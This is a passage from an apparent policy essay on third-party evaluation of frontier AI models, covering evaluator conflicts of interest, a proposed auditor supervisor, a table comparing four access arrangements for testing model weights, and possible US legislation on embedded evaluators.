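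The companies are right to worry that information that helps an outsider judge a model's risks can also help a competitor build one, and METR has people inside both companies. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. The bar on working inside two companies seems reasonable, but having staff watch would discourage employees from speaking freely, and METR had asked for private interviews. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, provided the delay has a limit.

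To deal with these conflicts, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and pay for auditors that doesn't depend on the company. They also want a supervisor for the auditors, like the board that oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies. The supervisor could strike off bad auditors, and the government would approve its standards. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from a market in private audits but would also be the first to face the new supervisor.

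### Four arrangements compared

The developer and the government could also test models in a facility they control jointly. The developer would deliver encrypted weights and each side would hold part of the key, so neither could run or copy the model alone. Both would keep logs. An enclave provides similar control through hardware, but a joint facility could also accommodate people, cyber ranges and long agent runs. Its weakness is that either side could stop a test by withholding its part of the key, unless a law or contract specified when it had to provide it.

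| Arrangement | Depth of access | Independence | Security risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Usually black-box, with some internal signals if the developer adds them | Weak: the developer can change, slow or withdraw the model | Lowest: the weights stay where they are | Low: staff and tokens |
| Evaluator on the company's premises | Up to white-box, plus training records, staff and incidents | Depends on who chooses, pays and publishes | Low: more insiders but no new copy | Moderate: mainly skilled staff |
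| Jointly controlled facility | White-box, but less information about training | Fairly strong: neither side can change the test alone | Medium: a new copy with two sets of guards | High, but shared |
| Government copy | White-box, including classified tests, but less information about training | Strong towards the developer, weak towards the government itself | Highest: a new site, new insiders and a target for states | Highest: $155–275 million to set up the proposed centre |

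For most tests, evaluators on the company's premises seem the best choice. They can see the most, and only a remote interface adds less risk of theft. A government copy of the weights is worth the extra risk mainly for secret tests that can't take place anywhere else, and for cases where the government has reason to think a developer is tampering with the model. Neither requires the government to keep a permanent collection of every company's weights.

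The on-site arrangement still lacks public authority. Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, though Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank's examiners work for its regulator, and the bank can't choose them or remove them because of what they find.

Governments could place their own staff inside the companies. In Europe, the AI Office could try this under its existing power to demand employee-level access, perhaps with security-cleared specialists borrowed from a member state. CAISI and AISI would need the companies' agreement or a new law, and American companies might be reluctant to let British officials in without Washington's approval.

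Legislation on embedded evaluators may be coming in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists them among five principles for American legislation. Legislators who adopt the idea will have to decide who appoints the evaluators and who can remove them. If the company does both, the law would mostly make permanent what Anthropic and OpenAI already do voluntarily.
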